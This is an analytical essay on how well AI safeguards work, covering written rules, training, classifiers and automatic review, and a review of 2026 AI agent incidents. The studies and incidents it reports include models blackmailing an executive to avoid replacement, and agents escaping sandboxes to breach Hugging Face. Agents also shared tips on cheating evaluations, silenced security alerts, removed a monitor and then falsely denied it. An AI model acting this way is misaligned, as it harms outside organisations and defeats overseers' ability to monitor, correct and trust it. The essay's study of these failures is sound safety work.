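The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a real effect. In the Volkswagen dilemma, the code's effect on the share of professionals willing to write the software could plausibly be anywhere from a 13-percentage-point drop to a 24-point rise. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, and both groups read that their employer cared about ethics, so the study compared a detailed code with a vague statement rather than with no statement. Of the earlier studies in other fields that McNamara and colleagues cite, several found fewer unethical decisions when people had a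 code, and others found no effect.

News stories may influence behavior more than principles do. After the test, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had agreed to write the software. They may have been more careful to begin with, but a company could easily tell new engineers what happened at PocketOS as well as giving them a list of values. A code of ethics is also much less specific than "never give the agent the live password", so this experiment is weak evidence against procedures that specify exactly what staff should do.

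### Promises by AI companies

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting the models' limitations, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence.

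The average score was 54 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure what outsiders can verify, so they probably understate what the companies did. A company got a zero whenever the researchers found no public evidence, and most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish any. Companies may have good reason to keep quiet about how they guard their model weights, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. The scores cover the White House commitments, not the more detailed safety frameworks that some companies have written. The study did not examine whether companies with higher scores had fewer incidents.

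Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because the White House created no way to monitor whether companies kept them. They want future commitments to state a specific goal and the evidence that would show it had been met, and they suggest that companies publish a progress report after six months. That would help, but companies' own reports could be unreliable, as Ontario hospitals' figures for checklist use may have been.

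### Prohibitions in a prompt

Testing whether AI models follow written rules is easier, because researchers can run the same scenario hundreds of times with and without the rule. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes experiments from 2025 on 16 models in simulated companies. In one scenario, a model manages a company's email and has instructions to promote American interests. The emails show that an executive is about to replace the model with one that has different goals, and that he is having an affair. In another, someone who claims to be from a rival company asks the model for confidential blueprints. The researchers designed each scenario so that the harmful action looked like the only way to achieve the model's goal.

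When Claude Opus 4 faced both replacement and a conflict over goals, it used blackmail in 96 of 100 runs and leaked blueprints equally often. Researchers then added instructions to its prompt not to jeopardise human safety, use personal affairs as leverage, or disclose confidential information to outsiders. Blackmail fell to 37 per cent and leaks to 75 per cent.

The rule is well worth adding, because writing a few lines of text takes almost no effort and prevented three-fifths of the blackmail. But it would be a poor safeguard on its own, because the model still resorted to blackmail more than a third of the time even though the rule named that exact behaviour.

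Other changes to the prompt had larger effects. In a version of the leak scenario with no threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 leaked the blueprints in 57 per cent of runs when its goal was to serve American interests, but in only 2 per cent when its goal was to put ethical principles first. When the researchers removed both the conflicting goal and the threat, none of the models blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked anything, once in 100 runs. Removing the reason for the harmful action, which is similar to elimination in the hierarchy of controls, worked better than forbidding the action.

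*From 8B to Frontier*, an informal study posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, reran these scenarios on 22 models from nine developers, usually 100 times for each set of instructions. A short safety instruction greatly changed how some models behaved but had little effect on others.

| Model | Harmful action | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Blackmail | 91% | 9% |
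| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Blackmail | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Leaking secrets | 54% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Blackmail | 99% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Blackmail | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek Chat | Blackmail | 72% | 74% |

A company therefore cannot know what a written instruction achieves until it has tested it on its own model, and it has to test again when it changes models. The two results for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggest that companies should also test each kind of harm separately. Careless wording can also make a model behave worse. V4 Pro leaked secrets in every run when the prompt said that all strategies were acceptable.

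In another condition, the prompt said that a compliance team would review the model's actions. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 91 to 71 per cent, much less than with the direct instruction. The prospect of monitoring may therefore restrain some models, but nobody was monitoring them in this test, and the sentence may have worked as another safety instruction.

The most recent OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, took the harmful action in at most 1 per cent of runs under every prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro still resorted to blackmail 95 per cent of the time. The low rates are encouraging but may be a weaker guide to real use than they seem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified the scenario as a test, and one reader suggested that other models had done so too. When researchers in the original experiments asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was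 being tested, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was a test.

Anthropic acknowledges that the scenarios were artificial. The scenarios put all the important facts close together and made the agent choose between failure and harm, whereas a real agent can usually do something else, such as ask for help. In 2025 the company knew of no real case of this behaviour. Its later case studies cover less dramatic misconduct that could more easily occur in an ordinary job, such as altering records or hiding a code change.

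The scenarios were also short, and a rule that works over a few emails could fail much later in a task. An agent that works for hours may lose track of an instruction it received at the start. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that one of its internal models followed instructions less well on long runs.

### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit broke a written rule outside the laboratory. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a network for software businesses, was using the agent to build an application. According to his public posts, he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted his live database anyway and wrongly told him that the data could not be restored.

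At PocketOS, the rule against destructive git commands did not literally cover the deletion. Lemkin's instruction did cover the deletion in his case, so better wording would probably not have saved his data. No one had threatened to replace the agent or given it a conflicting goal, which suggests that agents can break clear rules in ordinary circumstances.

A single case doesn't show how often agents violate code freezes. If they violated only one in 1,000, people would hear only about that one. But a company might reasonably find even that rate too high when a violation could destroy its data.

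Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, and by working on a mode in which the agent can plan changes but not make them. Both measures enforce a freeze by limiting what the agent can do. With a firmer instruction to obey freezes, customers would still have had to rely on the agent to follow it.

### Written principles in training

Other text that the model reads during a task can weaken the effect of a prompt. A developer can instead use written principles to train the model, so that they influence its behaviour whatever the prompt says. Anthropic calls its long document of such principles Claude's constitution. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of using it to prevent the behaviour in the blackmail experiments.

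Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model declining to do something harmful in situations much like the test. The average rate of harmful actions across three scenarios fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained why the model declined, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

A much smaller set of examples, in which a user had the dilemma and the model gave advice that followed the constitution, worked better still. The rate of harmful actions fell to about 1 per cent. When the researchers repeated the training but left out the step in which a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely, the rate was 19 per cent. So most of the benefit depended on how closely the examples followed the written text.

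They also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well, without showing it how to act in such a dilemma. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The test covered a single scenario and had a different starting point, so it doesn't show that training on documents works less well than training on examples of good advice.

Anthropic ran these experiments itself, but they have an advantage over tests of its newest products because the underlying models could not have learned about the blackmail scenario from the internet. Anthropic had trained those models before it published the scenario.

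heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports the company's statement that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about such scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. Training of that kind can make a test less useful by removing the symptom that it was meant to detect. A developer that relies on written principles therefore needs fresh evaluations to find out whether the model has absorbed them.

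The booking company could get this safeguard by picking a model that behaves well in independent tests, but it could not train the model to treat a reservation marked "pending" as a real customer's booking.

### Classifiers made from written rules

Developers can also use written rules to train a separate program that enforces them. This program is a *classifier*, which sorts text into categories such as harmless and harmful. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers start from a written procedure, a list of rules in ordinary language. The rules allow helping with college chemistry homework, for example, but not helping someone make a chemical weapon. AI models use the list to generate many example conversations of both kinds, and Anthropic trains a classifier on them. The classifier then reads real conversations and automatically blocks replies that break the rules.

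Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are deliberate attempts to get round a model's safeguards, from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The model had already had safety training, so the classifiers stopped about 95 per cent of the jailbreaks that its trained-in rules had failed to stop. Undisguised harmful requests would presumably have succeeded far less than 86 per cent of the time against the model alone.

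An early prototype of the classifiers refused too many harmless requests, according to Anthropic's announcement of the system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In the research paper of the same name (2025), an improved version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a test on 5,000 real conversations. The classifiers also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

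*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper version with two stages. The first is a simple check on calculations the model already makes as it writes a reply, so it adds almost no cost. It passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a more accurate second classifier, which reads the user's messages together with the model's replies. Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1 per cent, or about £1,000 a year in the example.

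In a month of trials on real traffic, the new version flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. That is about a third less than the 0.073 per cent refusal rate on real traffic that Cunningham and colleagues found when they rebuilt the older kind of system. This is a fairer estimate of the drop in refusals than Anthropic's figure of 87 per cent, which compares the new version with the first version. The saving in computing is still large when measured against the rebuilt system, because the new version needs only 3.5 per cent as much extra computing.

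The new version also seems harder to defeat, though the evidence is limited. In about 198,000 attempts, paid testers found one serious weakness, meaning a method that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers of the older system had found 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would have found about four in the new version on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance.

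These tests measured whether people could extract dangerous information, which is a different kind of harm from a deleted database. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is a classifier that checks its commands.

### Approval prompts and automatic review

Auto mode, the automatic reviewer in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, also depends on written rules. Anthropic gives the reviewing model more than 20 rules, which customers can edit, covering actions such as destroying data, turning off logs and sending internal files externally. The booking company could put the same rule in the agent's prompt and in the reviewer's list, but only the reviewer could stop a command the agent had already decided to run.

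Anthropic's experiment comes closest to directly comparing an automatic check with a procedure, because auto mode and the paid testers approving commands faced the same dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of them, and the testers blocked 13.6 per cent. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same as a session went on, unlike the testers' refusal rate.

Real use appears to show a smaller difference in the same direction. Anthropic had an AI model review sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, grading how harmful each was and whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with human approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

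That comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't give incident rates. Suppose each method had 100,000 sessions, and 63 of them contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 sessions with human approval and 2,625 in auto mode, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3 per cent with human approval and 2.4 per cent in auto mode, even though both methods were equally safe. Users also chose their own method, and cautious people may have chosen differently from careless ones.

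People also weaken the approval procedure in ways that an experiment cannot capture. About half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests turned off. A company that requires a person to approve every command may therefore have far less protection than it believes.

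Users rejected only 3 per cent of requests to approve a single command, but 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work. Many of those rejections were probably about style rather than safety. Still, people seem to pay more attention when a program asks them less often, about something that matters. Anthropic itself says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who does check each command carefully.

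OpenAI's automatic review also did fairly well in prompt injection tests that Anthropic commissioned from a firm called Trajectory Labs. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had full access and no reviewer, 19.03 per cent of the attacks succeeded. With the automatic review switched on, 5.83 per cent did. Anthropic had an interest in how a competitor performed, and the figures may be out of date because OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon afterwards.

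An automatic reviewer may also be cheaper than a procedure. An engineer who approves 100 requests a day, spending ten seconds on each, spends nearly 17 minutes on approvals. At £30 an hour, that costs about £8 a day, and much of that pays for approvals given without thought. Auto mode uses some extra computing for each action, but Anthropic has stopped charging for this on several of its plans. According to Anthropic, business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25 per cent more code changes, but they may already have been keener users of the agent.

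### How far the results can be compared

| Safeguard | Harm counted | Without it | With it | Known costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three prohibitions in a prompt | Blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in an invented company | 96% | 37% | A few lines of text |
| Constitution and stories in training | Blackmail by an experimental Claude model | 65% | 19% | Extra training by the developer |
| First constitutional classifiers | Successful jailbreaks | 86% | 4.4% | 0.38 points more refusals; 23.7% more computing |
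| OpenAI's automatic review | Successful prompt injections | 19% | 5.8% | Extra computing |
| Approval by paid testers | Dangerous commands that got through | 100% | 86% | Staff time |
| Auto mode | Dangerous commands that got through | 100% | 11% | Extra computing; 0.4% of harmless actions blocked in a separate test |

Only the last two rows use the same test. The others differ in the harm, the model and whether someone was attacking the system, so reductions of 95 per cent and 61 per cent don't show that classifiers are better than prompts. Results also vary too much within each kind of safeguard to support that conclusion. A written instruction prevented about 90 per cent of GPT-4.1's blackmail and none of DeepSeek Chat's. Auto mode did far worse in the outside test built around ambiguous requests than in Anthropic's own experiment.

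A prohibition in a prompt costs so little that a company should write one whatever other safeguards it buys, but it shouldn't rely on the prohibition to stop the model. For actions that a program can recognise, such as running a dangerous command, these tests favour adding an automatic check over asking staff to approve every action.

The two safeguards should also work better together than either does alone. If an agent without safeguards would take 100 harmful actions in a year, an instruction that prevents 60 per cent of them would leave 40, and a check that stops 89 per cent would leave 11. Using both would leave between four and five, if their effects are independent.

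The agent's errors and the reviewer's may not be independent, because most of auto mode's known misses came from reading a vague request as permission. An agent that reads "clean up the old bookings" as permission to delete current ones will break the written rule in a case the reviewer is also likely to miss. The booking company could reduce this risk by writing down a cutoff date for "old" bookings and giving it to both the agent and the reviewer.

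## Which safeguards failed in the AI agent incidents of 2026

Real incidents differ from tests as evidence because nobody arranged them to suit a particular safeguard. AI companies disclosed a series of them in 2026. Most happened while a company was training or testing its agents, but the agents reached other people's real systems. In each case, did a written rule prohibit the action, and was a monitoring tool running? If a tool was running, did it detect the problem, did anyone respond, and did the attempt to stop the agent work?

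### The Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

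OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI had several chances to notice that something was wrong (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The table is based on OpenAI's own account.

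| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who later handled the 5 July alert did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using the board, and advised that the run need not stop |
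| 5 July | Another alert followed after agents overloaded a shared service | Staff took the service offline, repaired it and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the evaluation, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day |

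Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that the company learned of the breach only a week afterwards, and argues that near-real-time monitoring is critical. That seems right, but faster detection would not have been enough. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, staff investigated an alert from an instrument and correctly concluded that supposedly isolated agents were communicating, but they let the run continue.

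People who favour written procedures can fairly cite this part of the case. A one-line rule that any unauthorised internet access stops the run, and that a named manager must approve the restart, would have taken almost no effort to introduce and might have ended the matter in May. However, OpenAI says its new escalation rules add to an incident response plan it already had. Staff evidently didn't learn from that plan that this particular behaviour was serious.

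The repair after the 5 July alert was also too narrow. Staff closed the gaps they had found, but within a day of the restart the agents had found others and were back on the internet. The US agencies' October practices recommend replaying an incident against the new controls. A replay might have revealed the remaining gaps, but only if it let agents look for new routes instead of repeating the old one.

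Stopping the agents took longer than finding them. OpenAI blocked the evaluation on 20 July and reported that by 23 July it had shut down all workloads using the main model's family. It then found another version of the model still in use and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

Hugging Face's own defences worked better. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face said it had caught and contained the attack, and that it disclosed it five days before OpenAI named its models as the source. Wijk and colleagues found that activity fell sharply by 12 July, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended.

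### Safeguards missing from the tests

OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, so it ran the evaluation without many of the safeguards in its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents being evaluated. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It made this estimate after studying the attack and tuning a monitor to recognise similar behaviour, so the monitors it had in July might have done worse. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the response had been better than the one on 27 June.

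The lack of written instructions also mattered. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. Giving the model the standard instructions from OpenAI's products, along with the software that normally surrounds it, could reduce this behaviour by a factor of more than 100. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it changed the instructions and the software together, so the effect of the instructions alone is unknown.

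Even without those instructions, the agents' training had given them some idea of what was wrong. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the others. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly took part. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

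Everything depended on the sandbox, which OpenAI had tested. On 9 July its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the same agent then got round them through a previously unknown flaw. This limits the case for automatic stops. Unlike a British train with automatic brakes, a capable agent may spend days looking for a way past its controls, and one success is enough if it can tell a thousand other agents.

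OpenAI might also have removed the agents' reason for breaking out by checking in advance that the tasks could be solved. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Checking them would have been tedious, and on a very hard test it is not always clear which tasks can be solved, but no other measure in this case would have come closer to eliminating a hazard. Agents would also have had less reason to attack anyone if they could have reported that a task looked broken and stopped without penalty.

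### A German wiki and an Australian health portal

Before the Hugging Face attack, other OpenAI agents had used DseWiki, a German site for programmers, as a message board. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, then found roughly 17,000 posts there by AI agents. The agents exchanged advice on cheating in evaluations and hiding their behaviour.

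*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes about two months of this activity. The wiki's human moderators noticed and began deleting pages in June, but one agent posted a workaround for the others. The posts stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers infer that OpenAI had found out and shut the agents down, though OpenAI has not said when it learned of the episode. It did not confirm the episode until September, after Reuters had reported it.

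If the researchers are right, somebody detected the problem and the stop worked, but the warning didn't help anyone outside the company. Hugging Face might have prepared differently if it had known in June that OpenAI's agents were writing to outside websites. After the July attack, two members of the US Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says the company refused to answer. The European Commission did receive a report about the wiki, though it would not say when. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two. Supporters of written rules would expect this result, but one case isn't enough to show that legal duties work better than requests.

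OpenAI's agents used ten more websites in a similar way to the wiki, including a chemistry teacher's site, against the instructions in their evaluation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. One software developer suggested that the agents had been clever about leaving information behind because they were supposed only to read. A sandbox that could fetch pages but not send anything would have enforced the read-only instruction, but building one is harder than it sounds because even a page request carries some information.

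An OpenAI agent also got into the public portal for Australia's Medicare statistics on 18 June. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and the government said no personal information was involved. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public on 24 September, 98 days later, and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The direct harm seems to have been small, but a government that doesn't know about an intrusion cannot check what else the intruder touched, so late notification can make a minor incident worse.

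### Test environments open to the internet

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three in which its models had broken into real organisations. The models were playing "capture the flag", a security exercise in which the player breaks into a practice computer to find hidden text. The test environments should have been cut off from the internet, but someone had set them up wrongly, so the models could reach it.

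The review, which relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, missed a fourth case. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. ITPro reports that the incident happened in January, when Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally put its practice target out of reach, making the task impossible. Anthropic had therefore held the evidence for months without detecting the incident.

Other developers had similar incidents. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked a company during a misconfigured test. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. The security firm Irregular ran the tests for both, and its spokesperson linked Meta's incident to the problem that Anthropic had just disclosed. Several organisations seem to have relied on the same weak point, much as one contractor maintained both of the instruments that failed at Buncefield.

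The missing safeguard here was a simple check that the test environment couldn't reach the internet. Before each evaluation, a program could try to reach an outside website from the test environment and block the evaluation if it succeeds. A checklist item telling an engineer to try this would also work, but an engineer in a hurry might skip it. Neither approach requires measuring the model.

A clear written boundary did not always keep models within scope. In an evaluation that the UK AI Security Institute started on 25 July, the prompt listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved a model from another developer. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August. The rule's failure rate depends on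 the number of runs.

Correcting a model after it has started an attack may be harder still. The Associated Press describes another test by the institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software developer into approving malware. Anthropic later found in a review that it was "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people.

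### An alert in 15 minutes

By September, OpenAI's monitoring had become much faster. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's account of OpenAI's report. An alert came within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop then failed for hours.

Detection had improved from days in July to minutes, but the agent kept its access because the automatic stop did not work. Automatic stops need testing as much as alarms do. OpenAI could have found the fault by staging a harmless violation and timing how long the run took to end.

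### Agents that weakened their monitors

On 3 October, a researcher at OpenAI asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn comments from the workplace chat app into evaluation tasks, and told it not to send anything. According to SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, the most detailed account, the agent was repairing some software 82 messages later when it applied the same instruction to automatic security alerts. It had the list of recipients emptied and the notifications turned off. The monitor kept running and storing its findings, but the people who should have received them were no longer notified.

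A second agent, working for the first, had advised against this as unsafe, but the first agent went ahead anyway. So the written rule influenced the first agent, but in the wrong situation. The researcher probably meant "don't bother my colleagues" and had no reason to think about security alerts.

Three days later, a programmer asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy a method from another project, which did not use a monitor. The agent removed the monitor from the programmer's code. It also replaced a test that checked for the monitor with one that checked for its absence. Entrelíneas' *Dos agentes de inteligencia artificial de OpenAI* reports in Spanish that another agent had told it not to disable the monitor, "not even temporarily". When the programmer asked the agent whether it had removed an active monitor, it wrongly answered no.

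Both agents treated an ordinary request as permission for something the user had not considered. Anthropic's auto mode made most of its known errors the same way, and *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the October cases in the same terms. But the agents may instead have been avoiding oversight. *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* (The Vanguard USA) reports that OpenAI is developing tests of whether its models have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. OpenAI told reporters that it had no satisfying explanation yet, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times). Clearer instructions should help if the agents misunderstood, but might help much less if they were avoiding oversight.

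Accounts differ on how serious the cases were. Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them* says OpenAI classified the incident as highly critical, while SMARTmania and Entrelíneas report that neither case reached the top level and that no automatic stop ended either session. Nobody outside OpenAI was affected. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes that both models were already available to the public.

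OpenAI had also seen agents launch other software with monitoring switched off, so it was still monitoring the agents but not that software. SMARTmania explains that an agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, cannot easily turn off its own monitor because the monitor runs on a separate service that the agent cannot reach. Evaluations are easier to start without a monitor, since OpenAI does not require monitoring for its weaker models. Where a monitor runs may therefore matter as much as how accurate it is.

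### Where the safeguards failed

| Case | Written rule | Instrument | Detection | Response | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | No product instructions; agents recognised the attack as out of scope | Security alerts; no monitoring of reasoning | Warnings from late May; attack traced on 20 July | Staff let the run continue in June | Sandbox failed; Hugging Face contained the attack |
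| German wiki | Unclear | Unclear | Wiki moderators noticed by June | Moderators deleted pages; OpenAI confirmed it in September | Deletions failed; posts later ended |
| Anthropic's breaches | Unclear | Stored transcripts | Later search, which missed one case | Anthropic contacted the first three organisations | Test environment was open |
| UK institute's test, July | Prompt listed forbidden systems | Unclear | Institute found 19 events | Institute told OpenAI on 3 August | Unclear |
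| Medicare portal, June | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Public learned 98 days later | Agent got in |
| Training run, 20 September | Unclear | Monitor running | Within 15 minutes | Alert sent | Automatic stop failed for hours |
| Silenced alerts, 3 October | Agent applied "send nothing" too widely | Monitor kept recording | Findings reached nobody | None through the alerts | No automatic stop |
| Removed monitor, 6 October | Agent overrode an instruction to keep the monitor | Agent removed it from the code | Unclear | Programmer asked and got a false answer | No automatic stop |

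No single safeguard would have prevented all of these incidents. Nobody at Anthropic was watching for real intrusions, and the best monitors were not running during OpenAI's July evaluations. More spending on monitoring tools would probably have helped in both cases. In the June alert and the wiki episode, people at OpenAI apparently knew enough to act or to warn others, but they had no rule about when to do so. The October agents had instructions but misapplied them.

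The accuracy of the instruments mattered little. Anthropic's search of its transcripts missed a case, but elsewhere the monitor was absent, people did not act on its alert, the attempt to stop the agent failed, or an agent had cut the connection between the monitor and the staff. A company that had spent its whole budget on reducing false positives would have gained almost nothing in these cases. This fits the idea of fixing the weakest step first, although that step is much harder to identify before an incident than after one.

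### How much the cases can show

These eight cases are a tiny and unusual sample. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, citing Axios, reports that the two companies are reviewing tens of thousands of incidents, though some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and expects to spend months searching about 50 petabytes of data. The published cases may be the most serious, the easiest to document, or the ones journalists had already found.

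Most of the evidence also comes from the companies. METR and Redwood took no payment for their investigation, but the three researchers had six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the alerts. The account of who saw what in May and June therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements, and OpenAI has an interest in presenting the failure as a set of fixable gaps. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that such groups depend on the companies for continued access, which may limit how hard they push. But OpenAI's admission that staff saw the message board and let the run continue is believable because it is so embarrassing.

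Companies seldom publish their successes, so the table makes safeguards look worse than they are. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of one such success, involving a model designed to work alone for long periods. Evaluations before release had not revealed the model's unwanted behaviour, but OpenAI had given the model to only a limited group of staff and was monitoring how they used it. The company spotted the problem, paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. These steps all worked, and the small number of users limited the damage in the meantime.

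Ordinary defences outside the deploying company also prevented harm. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while practising tasks on random web pages. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Agents that tried to hack Canadian and US government websites apparently failed. These were still incidents, because the agents exceeded their authority.

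Many of the cases come from tests of hacking ability in which the companies had deliberately removed safeguards. They are better evidence about how to run dangerous experiments than about a booking company's agent. The October cases are closer to ordinary work, because they began with routine requests from programmers.

### What companies and banks changed

| | Instruments | Barriers and automatic stops | Written rules |
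|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitoring of reasoning in more training and tests; extra sensors; tests for evasion of monitoring | Tighter network isolation; stronger sandboxes; automatic review that blocks attempts to disable monitors | A 30-minute rule for pausing; clearer authority to stop and restart; a framework for disclosing misbehaviour |
| US banks | Records of what each agent used and did, and who approved it | Narrower access and credentials; limits on running time and workload; kill switches under review | Defined permissions for each agent; plans for working without it |

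OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the company is extending this monitoring broadly. It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Better training may explain the drop, but Astra's reasoning also reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did, so some of the drop could come from the monitor missing more.

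One remedy is a written rule. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff needed a reason to stop the run. It would have been quick enough in July, when the agents spent days preparing their attack, but too slow to prevent a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the alert, and on tools that can halt every run of a given type at once.

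In September, OpenAI adopted a framework for reporting model misbehaviour, and it will publish some cases before it has fixed the cause. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes the first six cases. In one, a model answering a routine question about a Californian county's earnings used an access key without authorisation, failed to find the figures, and made some up. Publishing such cases could warn other developers about a weakness they share. Irregular's customers might have wanted such a warning. However, the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what goes in it.

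Some companies responded by changing the model or withholding it from users. Anthropic is adjusting its training after the false police tip. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of unauthorised behaviour, one of the few clear cases in which concerns raised before release led a company to hold back a model. A delay prevents all customer incidents with the model while it lasts, but the company cannot sell the model during that time.

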